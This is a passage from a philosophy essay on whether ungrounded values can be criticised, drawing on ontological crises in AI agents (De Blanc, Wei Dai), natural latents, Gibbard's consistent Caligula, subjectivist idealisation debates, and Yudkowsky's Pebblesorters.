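3. Choose the maps so that each model can stand in for the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, works out there what an action would do, and translates the result back, it should get what the new model predicts. So φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The models should also predict similar observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀.
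4. Measure each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as one becomes a worse approximation to the other. Add up the mismatches and search for the maps that make the total as small as possible.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by their probabilities.

De Blanc tests this on an agent in a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five cells. In the best result from ten searches, the two ends of the new corridor map to the two ends of the old one. The second cell maps to the old second cell, and the fourth to the old third. The middle cell maps to the old second cell with probability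 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, which is what most people would expect.

A different goal would have been harder to translate. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second of the four cells, the new second cell would have a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, although the original goal did not imply that the middle of a five-cell corridor was half as good. The maps between the two models are also imperfect. In the new corridor, moving right from the middle always leads to the fourth cell, but if we translate the middle cell into the old model, move right there and translate back, we reach the fourth cell only about 36% of the time.

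The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that most examples of ontological crises have a fairly obvious solution, and the corridor is one of these. Losing a god is less straightforward. Suppose Agnes used to think that the god answered her prayers by giving her a feeling of peace, and now thinks that praying calms her for ordinary psychological reasons. Both models predict that she will pray and then feel at peace. De Blanc's procedure would probably match "at peace after praying" in the new model with "the god is pleased" in the old one, because the two play the same part in her predictions. She would then value the feeling of peace at 50 and go on praying.

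This conflicts with the view of the adviser, who kept her goal fixed and told her that prayer would not achieve it. It also seems to misidentify what she wanted, which was for the god to be pleased. The feeling was only a sign that it was. The procedure can't produce the result that nothing in the new model matches what she wanted, because φ must assign every new state to some state of the old model. It can treat the new states as having no value only if the old model already includes a state in which there is no god. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and offers it as a first attempt.

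### Is losing faith really a crisis?

Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) argues that losing a god is a fairly mild ontological crisis, if it is one at all. Dai's example of a severe one is a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its model of the world contains coins, furniture, people and pets, until a prankster replaces it with a model based on particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of everyday objects as input, and the robot crashes because the new model doesn't provide one.

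Dai thinks people are in a similar position without noticing it. In everyday life we divide the world into ourselves, other people and lifeless matter, and our preferences rely on this division. We treat pain almost as a label attached to a person. Physics has no such labels, and nobody can say exactly which movements of particles amount to pain. We get by because we keep the everyday model and use physics only when we need it. Dai doubts this would still work in a future where people could copy or merge their minds.

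Compared with that, Agnes has lost very little. Her old model contained gods, herself, other people and lifeless matter, and Dai points out that her new one is the same model with the number of gods set to zero. The case of the doubting Agnes supports this view. When she gave the god a 10% chance of existing, she was already considering a world without it, and had decided that she would lose 3 and gain nothing from a day of worship there. To become an atheist, she only has to move her remaining 10% to that world.

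Commenters on the post make two objections. The first is that discovering something isn't real should be harder to adjust to than discovering it isn't fundamental. Apples are made of atoms, but people can still eat them. This seems right, and it explains why learning about atoms leaves most preferences unchanged while losing a god doesn't. The second concerns believers who care about their god's displeasure above everything else. When they stop believing, the things they used to ignore become all that matters to them, so a very small change in their model of the world might completely change their lives.

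### Is the choice of translation arbitrary?

Dai also suggests that there may be no good translation. Many people dislike arbitrariness in morality, so they would accept only a principled translation of their values. But evolution put our everyday models together piecemeal, so a principled translation may not exist. One commenter thinks the problem is instead that too many translations would be acceptable, and that we should not insist on only one.

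The philosopher W. V. Quine popularised a more general form of this worry. Two models can make exactly the same predictions and have completely different concepts inside, and then it is unclear whether there is a right way to translate one into the other. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that sometimes there is. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two things they can observe, such as two well-separated regions of a gas. Each uses hidden variables of their own to explain why the two regions are related. Alice can be certain that Bob's variables fix the value of hers, whatever they are, if and only if hers meets two conditions:

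- *Mediation*: once we know its value, one region tells us nothing more about the other.
- *Redundancy*: we could work out its value from either region alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. Each region has the same temperature, and once we know it, the details of one region don't help to predict the details of another.

This works because Bob's variables must account for everything the two regions have in common. By redundancy, that includes Alice's variable, so Bob's variables must contain it. The conditions are also necessary, because Bob could explain the relation by using a complete description of either region as his hidden variable. Both descriptions are sure to contain Alice's variable only if each region by itself determines it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, calls this work "a first answer"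 to whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours can't express.

De Blanc's agent with the thermostat can therefore go on caring about temperature in any new model that makes the same predictions and explains them as the theorem requires, without anyone making an arbitrary choice on its behalf. But Wentworth and Lorell point out that a variable meeting both conditions doesn't always exist. Agnes has a further problem, because believers and atheists often make different predictions, for instance about what happens after death. And even a perfect translation of the patterns she used the god to explain wouldn't settle whether those patterns were what she cared about.

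Agnes could keep up the rituals, seek the feeling of peace in other ways, do what the god would have wanted if it had existed, or give up the project. Her other desires may settle the matter. For example, she has a reason to go on being kind if she loved the god for its kindness, but she can stop worshipping if she did it to stay out of hell.

But suppose that Agnes wanted to please the god for its own sake and cares equally about everything that might replace it. Her old values don't favour any of the options, so she has to pick one, as a shopper picks between two identical cans of soup. Her new aim would have an arbitrary origin, but so did the woman's support for the football club near her flat, which a subjectivist had no complaint about. An objectivist can say that kindness is a better choice than empty ritual. But that claim doesn't depend on what Agnes used to believe, so it is advice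 about what to value rather than a translation of her old values.

### Arbitrary, illogical or only impossible to satisfy

Some worshippers draw arbitrary distinctions. A man might pray to the god of one river and ignore the god of the next, although he thinks both are equally likely to exist and equally deserving. But treating two real neighbours this way would be just as arbitrary. If Hubin is right that no basic desire rests on a reason, devotion to an unreal god is no more ungrounded than any other. The devotion isn't illogical either, unless the idea of the god contradicts itself.

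Still, nothing Agnes does will please her god. Once she knows this, she has a good reason to stop fasting, unless she has come to like it. This also explains why her wish to be rid of a headache seems so much more sensible, since she knows that the headache is real and an aspirin will probably work. But this difference in what she can achieve doesn't show that being free of headaches is more worth wanting than the love of a god would have been.

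A widow who knows that her husband is dead may still want more than anything to have breakfast with him tomorrow. She has no false belief, and she doesn't lay a place for him. Nothing can satisfy her desire, yet she could explain at length why she has it, and nobody would call it arbitrary. If Agnes stops believing in her god but still wishes that it existed and was pleased with her, a subjectivist has no more reason to criticise her wish than the widow's. An objectivist might think one wish is better supported than the other, depending on what the marriage was like and what the god would have been like. The objectivist would then have to judge a cruel god differently from a kind one, even though neither exists.

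## A consistent but cruel value system: the emperor Caligula

Agnes may give up a great deal for her devotion, but it harms nobody else. In a 1999 essay, Allan Gibbard imagined a value system that would harm almost everyone. He gave it to a version of Caligula, who ruled Rome from AD 37 to 41 and had a reputation for being cruel and unpredictable. Gibbard's Caligula is cruel but consistent. His one basic desire is for other people to suffer as much as possible. He has no false beliefs, makes no mistakes in reasoning, and none of his other desires gives him a reason to hold back.

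The criticisms of the other characters don't apply well to Caligula. He can rank any two outcomes by how much other people suffer in them, so his preferences aren't circular like Maurice's. His victims are real and he can hurt them, whereas Agnes could never please her god. He does treat his own pain differently from everyone else's, but most people do the same.

The Caligula example poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks that reasons come from what agents value. Either Caligula has a reason to torture people, or a person can be consistent and fully informed and still have mistaken values. Followers of Hume usually accept that Caligula has a reason, while objectivists say that his values are mistaken. Followers of Kant tend to reject both options, because they think nobody who reasoned properly could have Caligula's values.

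### What a coherent Caligula would be like

Sharon Street accepts that Caligula has a reason to torture. She puts him among the "ideally coherent eccentrics", along with the man who is indifferent to Tuesdays.

Her theory, called Humean constructivism, treats valuing something as judging that one has a reason to promote it. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a philosophy seminar, explains that, on this theory, a fact is a reason for someone if the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgements about reasons. Suppose a woman judges that she must get to Rome immediately, and flying is the only way. She then has a reason to board a plane, even if she wrongly thinks she could drive, because her judgement about Rome commits her to it.

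Caligula can be wrong about some of his reasons. If he exiles a senator to make him suffer, and the senator turns out to love the countryside, Caligula has failed by his own standard. But scrutinising his values will never give him a reason not to make the senator suffer, because nothing else he values conflicts with it.

Street tries to make this easier to accept by asking us to imagine such people in detail. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* quotes her example of a woman who would rather starve to death than lose her trim figure. Real people with anorexia usually want many other things, such as to see their friends and grow old, so we assume this woman is sacrificing something she cares about. Street asks us to suppose instead that the woman knows all the facts and has no deeper values that condemn her aim. Street thinks that after long talks with her, we might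 say "Go for it".

We also have to distinguish the historical Caligula from Gibbard's. The historical Caligula presumably wanted to stay alive, and officers of his own guard murdered him after less than four years in power, so his cruelty may well have been a mistake by his own standards. Gibbard's Caligula wants to live only so that he can hurt more people, and he has no pity to suppress. He is more like a hostile alien than a human tyrant, and it is easier to believe that an alien isn't confused about anything.

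Street's view also doesn't require us to let Caligula keep torturing people. Our reasons depend on our own values, so we have excellent reasons to stop him, and his victims have even better ones. We can call him cruel and say that what he does is morally wrong. Saying that he has a reason to torture means only that torture serves what he cares about.

Still, nobody would encourage Caligula to act on his values. Encouraging the starving woman to act on hers might show respect for her right to run her own life, but Caligula is ending other people's lives. Imagining him in detail may convince us he isn't confused, but many people will still think his victims' agony gives him a reason to stop.

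In *How to be a Subjectivist*, Sobel (2017) regards this belief about morality as the most compelling case against subjectivism, and tries to explain why people would hold it even if it were false. Many people believe in an afterlife that depends on how they behave, which would give them a powerful selfish reason to be good. People who harm others often get caught. Most of us also dislike hurting people, and we grow up with stories in which the villain always loses. So nearly everyone we meet has strong reasons of their own to be decent, and we rarely think hard about what an agent without those concerns would have reason to do.

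This explains well why people might wrongly believe that cruelty never benefits the cruel person. It is less convincing about Caligula, because someone who has put aside all thoughts of hell, prison and fairy tales may be just as sure that Caligula has a reason to stop. Sobel can say that our own dislike of hurting people still influences us, but an objectivist will say that we dislike it because we can see what is wrong with it.

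### Why contingent values might keep their hold

If Street is right, our own values are contingent too. She thinks human beings have similar reasons only because they have similar natures and circumstances. On her view, if evolution had made us like Caligula, we would have had reason to torture. This may make it seem hard to keep taking kindness seriously.

According to Street, this worry assumes that we could set aside all our values and then ask which ones to adopt. But someone who had done that would have no standard for preferring one answer to another, so the question would make no sense. We can examine a value only by relying on other values. When we examine kindness this way, we usually still endorse it, and by our present values a world in which we had all turned out like Caligula would have been far worse.

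Contingency also doesn't weaken most other attachments. A father knows that if he had missed a certain party, he would never have met his daughter's mother and might now love a different child. He doesn't conclude that he should love his daughter less. But he also doesn't think everyone else has a reason to love her as he does, whereas many people think everyone has a reason not to torture. Street can explain why we should keep our values, but her view doesn't give Caligula a reason to follow them.

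*Applications in Metaethics* raises a different problem. Street says that she is only describing what valuing involves, without assuming anything about what people ought to do. Suppose you judge that your brother must get to Rome and can only get there by flying. Your judgements imply that he has a reason to board a plane. It doesn't follow that he really has one, because you might be wrong about what he should do. Similarly, Caligula's judgements imply that he has a reason to torture. To conclude that he really has one, we need the further claim that people's own judgements settle what reasons they have. That claim may be true, but an objectivist denies it, and we can't establish it just by describing what valuing involves.

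### Would every rational person give up cruelty?

Michael Smith hopes to avoid the dilemma by showing that reflection would change Caligula. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argues that we have a reason to do something only if all fully rational people would want us to do it in our circumstances. Being fully rational involves knowing the facts and making one's desires more unified, much as a scientist looks for a theory that explains separate observations. For example, a woman who wants to help her sister, her neighbour and a lost tourist might come to want to help people in general. Smith expects that everyone who did this thoroughly would end up wanting the same things, and he finds some encouragement in moral disputes that people have largely settled by argument, such as the one over slavery.

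Caligula's desires are already as unified as they could be, because his single basic desire explains everything else he wants. We also learn little about him from agreement among human beings, because people who argued about slavery could usually appeal to some sympathy that their opponents already had. Sobel doubts that immorality must involve a non-moral mistake. He says it would be surprising if everyone who made something ugly had to be incoherent or wrong about some non-aesthetic fact, and the same seems true of cruelty.

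Smith's argument about agony was that a fully rational person would not want to interfere with anyone's ability to think and act. Caligula needs to protect his own ability to plan, but that doesn't explain why he must care about his victims' abilities. If the explanation is that the difference between him and them is arbitrary, he can give Hubin's reply that it isn't arbitrary from his point of view.

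Smith accepts that if fully rational people would not converge, there are no reasons of the kind he describes. A single coherent Caligula who refused to change would then leave the rest of us without a reason to be kind, a worse result than the one Street accepts.

Korsgaard argues from what it takes to be an agent at all. The lectures that Gibbard was discussing, published as *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), contain an argument that runs roughly as follows:

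1. People can step back from their impulses and ask whether to act on them, so they need reasons in order to act.
2. They get these reasons from their practical identities, which are descriptions under which they value themselves, such as "parent" or "doctor".
3. They need some practical identity or other because they are human, meaning that they are creatures who need reasons.
4. So anyone who values anything must value their own humanity.
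5. Other people's humanity is the same as one's own, so consistency requires valuing theirs too.

Caligula can challenge the last step. He might accept that his humanity makes his aims matter to him, and that a victim's humanity makes the victim's aims matter to the victim, but deny that this gives him a reason to help the victim. Similarly, a chess player can recognise that her opponent has as good a reason to win as she does without having any reason to help him. Korsgaard replies that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are. If you tell someone that he is hurting you, he can't hear your words as mere noise, because you have given him something to take into account. But Caligula understands his victim perfectly and does take the cries of pain into account, as a reason to continue.

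Street objects to an earlier step in Korsgaard's argument, the claim that people need some practical identity. It is unclear what makes this a need. If the need depends on something people already value, it might not apply to everyone. If it is supposed to apply to someone who has set aside all values, Street's objection is that such a person has no standard left.

Seeman (2009), in *Moral Reasons Arbitrariness*, finds a related difficulty in Korsgaard's account of maxims, the principles on which people act. If maxims depend on practical identities, they rest on something people did not choose for reasons, and "torturer" could be such an identity. If maxims depend on their form alone, they are too empty to rule out cruelty. The complaint about unchosen identities depends on the assumption that a value is defective unless a reason supports it, which Hubin would deny. But Korsgaard can't simply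 agree with Hubin, because she wants an argument that would bind Caligula too.

On Parfit's view, the victims' agony is a reason not to torture them, whatever Caligula wants. Thinking well, for Parfit, involves responding to such reasons as well as being consistent, so Caligula thinks badly even if his values are consistent. This conclusion matches what most people believe about Caligula.

Street replies that if one value system is correct independently of what anyone values, we would need extraordinary luck to have it. Countless value systems are coherent, and the people who hold them could all be equally confident. Believing that ours is correct would be like believing we hold the winning ticket in an enormous lottery. Objectivists answer that we know each lottery ticket has the same chance, but we have no reason to think that "agony is good" is as likely to be true as "agony is bad". This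 seems a fair answer, although Caligula could defend his own values in the same way. Parfit can say that Caligula would be wrong, but he can't say that reflection would lead Caligula to see it.

*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) suggests that the real difficulty is that we can still ask what to do even if there are truths about what we ought to do that don't depend on our minds, and we know them. Caligula might agree that he ought, in this sense, to stop torturing people, and still go on. Parfit would say that nobody who really understood what it is to have a decisive reason could treat what to do as an open question.

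### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Most subjectivists would not accept Parfit's view, but they could still hope that Caligula would change under better conditions. The most detailed proposal is Brandt's test of whether a desire would survive vivid reflection on the facts, a process he calls cognitive psychotherapy. Someone who wants children, for example, would have to imagine the dirty nappies, the sleepless nights and the squabbling, as well as the good things about having them.

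Cognitive psychotherapy might reform many cruel people, who often avoid thinking about their victims. But it need not reform Caligula, because he pictures his victims' pain all the time, and the more vividly he pictures it, the more he enjoys it.

Even if the process did change Caligula, it would still be unclear whether he had been making a mistake. Hubin points out that vivid awareness of the facts could trigger an electrochemical reaction in the brain that destroyed a desire, or created a bizarre new one, without giving any reason for the change. Perhaps Caligula would faint at the hundredth image and wake up gentle. But if the same process made a kind nurse cruel, nobody would conclude that her kindness had been irrational.

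Hubin's tripe example made a similar point. So does the case of wanting to spend your life with someone when you would lose that desire if you knew their every thought. A desire that the process would create doesn't always give you a reason now, either. Suppose a woman would want to skydive if she pictured how much she would enjoy it. She has a reason to skydive, but Hubin says this is because she already wants pleasure. To explain her reason, we need only her actual desires and correct information about how to satisfy them.

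Brandt gives two reasons to care whether one's desires would pass the test. Irrational desires tend to make people less happy, and most people feel uncomfortable about having them. But Brandt admits that neither reason applies to someone who doesn't care about happiness or about avoiding this discomfort. Caligula is such a person, except that he cares about his own happiness when unhappiness would make him a less effective torturer.

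### Why correct anyone's desires?

Hubin's objections concern one kind of idealisation, whereas David Enoch asks why a subjectivist should idealise at all. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes Enoch's comparison with a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that the watch's battery is charged, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to check the battery. In the same way, improving people's desires makes sense if desires are a means of detecting what is valuable. But subjectivists think that desires *make* things valuable, so it is unclear what improving them is for.

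Subjectivists might answer that idealisation gives more plausible results. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart, although the two are incompatible and the marriage would make her miserable. It seems better to judge what is good for her by what she would want if she knew this than by what she wants now. Enoch replies that idealising to get better results is ad hoc unless there is some other reason to do it. He suspects that subjectivists have already decided on other grounds what is good for her, and have adjusted their theory to fit. He makes an exception for philosophers who want to revise our ordinary idea of value rather than describe it.

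Sobel finds this diagnosis surprising. Someone who wanted to rig a theory would hardly choose full information, because it is so difficult to know what a fully informed person would want. His own explanation repeats his point about pineapple, that informed desires are more truly *for* their objects. If we care about what the woman really wants, we first have to correct her picture of the marriage.

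Sobel compares this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might give her water between samples, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and change the order of the flavours. These precautions help her judge what each flavour is really like. The testers don't need to believe one flavour deserves to win, and they could run the test without knowing which flavour she was tasting.

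Enoch also claims that subjectivists ought to start with actual desires, because they want a person's good not to be alien to that person. Sobel replies that people don't usually feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. For example, visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and they don't regard the resulting desires as alien. Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

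Sobel's answer seems to justify correcting mistakes about what an option is like. But it gives a subjectivist no grounds for criticising Caligula, because he knows exactly what torture is like for his victims and wants it for that reason. If the subjectivist adds conditions until Caligula becomes kind, Enoch's suspicion will be justified.

### Procedures that are themselves arbitrary

Sobel distinguishes procedural idealisation from substantive idealisation. A substantive version might count only what Caligula would want if he wanted worthwhile things. That would rule out his cruel desires, but a subjectivist can't use it because it assumes some things are worthwhile whatever anyone wants. A procedural version improves how people form their desires, for example by giving them accurate information, without deciding in advance which desires they should end up with.

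But a procedure can be neutral in this way and still be arbitrary. Sobel gives the examples of counting only the desires a person has on Tuesdays, while wearing a hat, or when on heroin. None of these rules depends on some things being worthier of desire than others. If Caligula felt merciful whenever he wore a hat, the second rule would even give the answer we want. It would still be arbitrary, because we have no reason to think that the desires he has while wearing a hat show what he really cares about.

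Sobel therefore requires a procedure that reveals a person's genuine concerns. The person doesn't have to agree that it does, because people can be wrong about what they care about. This requirement excludes the hat, but more than one procedure may meet it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that different ways of idealising the same person could produce different results, with nothing to show which result has authority.

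An ordinary tyrant makes the problem clearer than Gibbard's Caligula does. Suppose he enjoys power but still has some pity. If he first learns in detail what his prisoners have suffered, he becomes gentle and later reads about his enemies' plots with regret. If he reads about the plots first, he becomes so angry that he is pleased when he later learns of his prisoners' suffering. He ends up knowing the same facts either way, yet each of his possible future selves thinks the other has gone wrong.

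It may not be possible to give him all the information at once. Sobel describes his earlier argument that to compare all the first kisses you might have had, you would need to know what each would have been like for someone who had never been kissed. But after experiencing one, you could no longer experience another that way. Some subjectivists avoid the problem by judging each possible life separately, according to how many of the desires in it are satisfied and how strong those desires are.

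The tyrant could choose between the procedures himself, but his choice might depend on whether he was feeling gentle or angry. A subjectivist could count only the desires that appear in every reasonable version of him, but then the tyrant would have no answer whenever the versions disagreed. Carlsmith accepts that some arbitrariness may be unavoidable, but points out that choosing a career feels different from picking between two identical bales of hay, even to someone who thinks neither choice has a right answer. The tyrant's choice feels like one he could get badly wrong, but on a purely subjectivist view there may be nothing for him to get wrong if his genuine concerns are balanced.

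### When an agent is too inconsistent to have reasons

On Street's theory, Gibbard's Caligula has reasons we wish he didn't have. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that the theory also implies some people lack reasons they clearly have. Suppose you judge that you ought to have something for lunch, and the café offers soup and salad. You also judge that you ought to have the soup rather than the salad, and that you ought to have the salad rather than the soup, although you know you can't have both.

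Street thinks that nobody can really make two judgements that conflict so openly. On her view, you have failed to judge anything about the soup or the salad, and reasons come only from judgements. So you seem to have no reason to choose either, although both are cheap, filling and tasty.

Your earlier judgement about lunch doesn't easily solve the problem. Street says that people who judge that they ought to do something are committed to having a reason to take any *necessary* means to it. Soup isn't necessary for lunch, because salad would do. We could extend the rule to anything that would achieve the aim. But then someone who ought to relieve their hunger would have some reason to kill themselves, since that would also relieve it. They may firmly judge that they have no such reason, and Street usually gives priority to firmly held judgements. If we let such judgements cancel the extended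 rule, we should presumably let them cancel the rule about necessary means too. A woman who wrongly thinks that she has no reason to fly would then lose her reason to get to Rome.

Street can resolve conflicts in which one judgement is more central than the other. In her example, a woman judges that she must eat a bowl of chili and that she must live a long and healthy life, not knowing that the chili contains peanuts, to which she has a fatal allergy. The judgement about her life takes priority because it is more central to what she values. *Applications in Metaethics* objects that this priority is itself a claim about what people ought to do. Street answers that we are asking about this woman's reasons, and her deepest values are the ones that make her who she is. But this answer doesn't help with a conflict about lunch, because a preference for soup isn't part of what makes anyone who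 they are.

Street also has to explain what makes judgements conflict. Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, argues that this can't depend only on what the person thinks. If it did, Caligula could make himself consistent just by deciding that he was. Sankaran proposes that the wider community helps to settle what a person's judgements mean and therefore what they rule out. Caligula's subjects could then show him that he had contradicted himself, but not that he should value mercy.

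A subjectivist can avoid the lunch problem by basing reasons on likings and desires instead of judgements, as Sobel prefers. You can like both soup and salad without contradicting yourself, and each liking gives you a reason even if you are confused about what you ought to order. The same change would make it harder for an ordinary tyrant to get rid of his reason to be merciful. If he still feels some pity for his prisoners, that pity gives him a reason to spare them, even if he sincerely judges that he has none.

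## Creatures that value only prime-numbered heaps: who decides what is arbitrary

Caligula cares about something that also matters to other people, since his victims want their suffering to stop. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky invented creatures whose main concern matters to no one else. In his parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), the Pebblesorters think the most important thing in the world is to build correct heaps of pebbles and scatter incorrect ones. They are sure that a heap of 19 is correct and a heap of 38 is not, but they can't say why. They haven't noticed that every correct heap contains a prime number of pebbles, so it can't be divided into smaller equal heaps of more than one pebble. None of them remembers how they came to care about heaps, though it may have begun as an accident of sexual selection a million years ago.

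Pebblesorters can make mistakes by their own standard. According to *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, a leader called Biko once built a heap of 91 pebbles and declared it correct, and his followers built many more. Over the centuries, educated Pebblesorters began to suspect that 91 was incorrect. They were right, because 91 = 7 × 13, so it isn't prime. They eventually scattered all these heaps, including Biko's original. They also fought a war over heaps of 1957. Seeing a heap of 19 beside a heap of 103 can convince them that 1957 is incorrect, although they don't realise that it is incorrect because 19 × 103 = 1957.

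Some readers wondered what would happen if a Pebblesorter discovered prime numbers. One thought that life might then seem pointless. Another expected the Pebblesorters to be delighted, because they could calculate which heaps were correct and stop fighting about it. The second guess seems better, since they want to build correct heaps, not to puzzle over which ones are correct.

Creatures that value only prime-numbered heaps of pebbles may have perfectly consistent values, and they can get what they want. The difference between 37 pebbles and 38 is mathematically real, since only 37 is prime. Their love of prime-numbered heaps is ungrounded, contingent and probably accidental in origin, but a subjectivist would say the same about our love of music. Most people will still feel that sorting pebbles is arbitrary in a way that music isn't.

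### What makes something seem arbitrary

Yudkowsky proposes that a thought feels arbitrary when we expect it to come with a justification and can't find one. If someone said the probability of finding life on Mars was 6.203 × 10⁻²³, the figure would sound arbitrary, because such a precise number ought to rest on some calculation. "Less than 1%" sounds less arbitrary, because we have a rough idea of what might support it. A rock isn't arbitrary on this account, because nobody expects it to have a justification.

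The proposal explains why we treat some ungrounded preferences differently from others. Parfit's altruist cares less about people more than a mile away, and we expect a reason for drawing the line at exactly one mile. We don't expect a thirsty man to justify wanting a drink, even though he may be no more able to justify his preference than the altruist is.

Yudkowsky then has to explain what a justification is. He suggests that a mind treats one thought as a justification for another if adding the first would make the mind accept the second or hold it more strongly. "Thought" here covers desires as well as beliefs. This definition is too broad to tell us what a good justification is. In the experiments on prices, thinking about a high number made students willing to pay more for a keyboard, but few people would defend a price by citing their social security number. Yudkowsky's purpose is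 more limited. He thinks the definition could show an AI system roughly where to look in a human mind for what people count as justifications, and the system could then learn the details itself.

Different minds accept different justifications, so they will find different things arbitrary. To a Pebblesorter, the thought that 19 is a correct heap size justifies splitting a heap of 38 in two, but to us it doesn't.

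### Arbitrary and p-arbitrary

Yudkowsky puts "p-" in front of a word for the Pebblesorters' counterpart of it. Splitting a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19 is p-right and not p-arbitrary. Music is p-pointless because it doesn't help anyone sort pebbles. A galaxy full of happy people but without any heaps would have no p-purpose.

It is tempting to infer that human values are as arbitrary as the Pebblesorters', since each side finds the other's pointless. Yudkowsky disagrees, for roughly these reasons:

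1. When we say "arbitrary" or "right", we mean what humans mean by those words.
2. In that sense, caring about people isn't arbitrary, but devoting one's life to sorting pebbles is.
3. Caring about people is p-arbitrary, but that is a different property.
4. So the fact that our values are p-arbitrary doesn't make them arbitrary.

Yudkowsky thinks worrying about being p-arbitrary would be a mistake, like worrying that birthday presents are dangerous because the German word *Gift* means poison. Humans and Pebblesorters could agree on all these facts, including that people shouldn't sort pebbles and that Pebblesorters p-should. He therefore denies being a relativist. He says he takes the human perspective not because it is human "but because it is right".

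Yudkowsky uses "right" to refer to things such as people staying alive, being happy and controlling their own lives, not to whatever the speaker happens to want. He uses a simpler example to show that a standard can have content even if someone rejects it. Five people find a pie in the woods, and one of them, Dennis, insists that it is fair for him to have all of it. If "fair" meant only "what everyone can be persuaded to call fair", there would be nothing in particular to persuade anyone of. Yudkowsky thinks that equal shares are fair whether or not Dennis agrees, and that refusing to give in to him isn't arbitrary.

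### A Pebblesorter could say the same

Readers of Yudkowsky's argument soon pointed out that it works just as well with the sides swapped. A Pebblesorter could argue that sorting pebbles isn't p-arbitrary, that human values are, and that Pebblesorters are therefore p-better than humans. Yudkowsky accepts this, so the symmetry doesn't contradict his view. But it does mean that anyone with a standard of their own can make the same argument. Caligula could invent the word "c-right" for whatever causes the most suffering and conclude that torture isn't c-arbitrary.

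Other readers complained that the view can't settle a conflict. Suppose the Pebblesorters want to break up our planet and arrange the rubble in a prime-numbered heap. A mediator could tell humans to do what they ought to do and Pebblesorters to do what they p-ought to do, but both sides would go back to fighting. One reader said that the point of morality was to arbitrate between groups with different interests, and that without arbitration the better-armed side would win.

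Yudkowsky replies that a conflict need not be a disagreement. Natural selection will leave a dying gazelle in pain even when the pain no longer helps it to survive or reproduce. We would rather spare the gazelle, but we aren't disagreeing with natural selection, which has no opinions about what is good. Similarly, Yudkowsky thinks that humans and Pebblesorters want different things without disagreeing about any fact. Game theory already studies how agents with different goals can bargain or fight. This reply seems right, but in making it Yudkowsky concedes that we can't use morality to mediate between the two sides.

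He also welcomed a reader's answer to the charge of relativism. Humans don't care whether heaps are prime, but nobody concludes that whether 19 is prime depends on who is asking. Likewise, we shouldn't conclude that whether kindness is right depends on who is asking just because Pebblesorters don't care about it.

Another reader offered a less favourable comparison. Five years may pass on Earth during a spaceship's journey while only one passes for its passengers. We could reserve the word "time" for time on Earth and say that the passengers were measuring "s-time". We would be saying nothing false, but we would hide the fact that how long the journey takes depends on where one measures it.

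Both comparisons are fair, which suggests the dispute is partly about words. Yudkowsky is right that kindness is still right even if someone is indifferent to it, but as his critics correctly point out, this gives the human standard an advantage only when it is judged by that same standard.

Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that people mean much the same thing by "right", and some readers doubted that they do. One objected that equal shares of the pie are fair only if merely being there entitles a person to some. If Dennis thinks carefully about this and still wants the whole pie, it is hard to tell on Yudkowsky's account whether he is mistaken about fairness or means something else by the word.

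### Why obey this standard?

It is hard to justify either of the two standards without taking it for granted. If we ask a Pebblesorter why she is splitting a heap of 38, she will say that she wants two heaps of 19. If we ask why she wants those, she will say that they are correct, and if we ask why she cares about correct heaps, she may have nothing to add. A pianist practising scales may say that they will help her to play a sonata, which she wants to play because it is beautiful, but she too will eventually run out of answers.

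If we try to justify each value by another, only three things can happen:

- The justification ends at a value that nothing else supports.
- It goes round in a circle. For example, the pianist plays in order to see her friends, and sees her friends in order to play with them.
- It never ends, because there is always another value behind the last one.

None of these ways of justifying a value seems to favour our values over the Pebblesorters'. They can stop at correct heaps as easily as we can stop at happiness. They can also argue in a circle, valuing heaps because heaps honour their ancestors and honouring their ancestors because it inspires better heaps. An endless series of justifications would always leave us needing one more value.

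In the dialogue *Is Morality Given?*, Yudkowsky explores whether some authority beyond anyone's values could end questions about which values are arbitrary, although neither speaker represents his own view. Subhan, who thinks morality is a matter of preference, imagines Space Cannibals who kill for fun and whom no fact or argument could persuade that murder is wrong. Obert, who thinks morality doesn't depend on preferences, guesses that they started from a bad axiom. Subhan asks how Obert can rule out that humans did too. He argues that if morality were independent of us, we might find a stone tablet commanding us to murder. We could ask why we should obey the tablet, God's commands or the structure of logic. Subhan concludes that obeying any of them would be our own decision, and therefore our preference.

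Obert rightly replies that this doesn't follow. A juror has to decide whether to believe a witness, but that decision doesn't make the witness honest. Obert adds that if a pill made him want to kill someone, murder would still be wrong. He also applies Subhan's question to human preferences, asking why anyone should follow them. The question therefore supports subjectivism only if subjectivists can explain why preferences themselves don't need a justification.

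### Hubin's ungrounded ends

Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, tries to give that explanation. Hubin describes the problem as a set of three claims that followers of Hume may seem to accept:

- Practical reason endorses things only as means to an agent's ends.
- Ends can't pass on reasons unless there are reasons for the ends.
- Reason can't assess ultimate ends in themselves.

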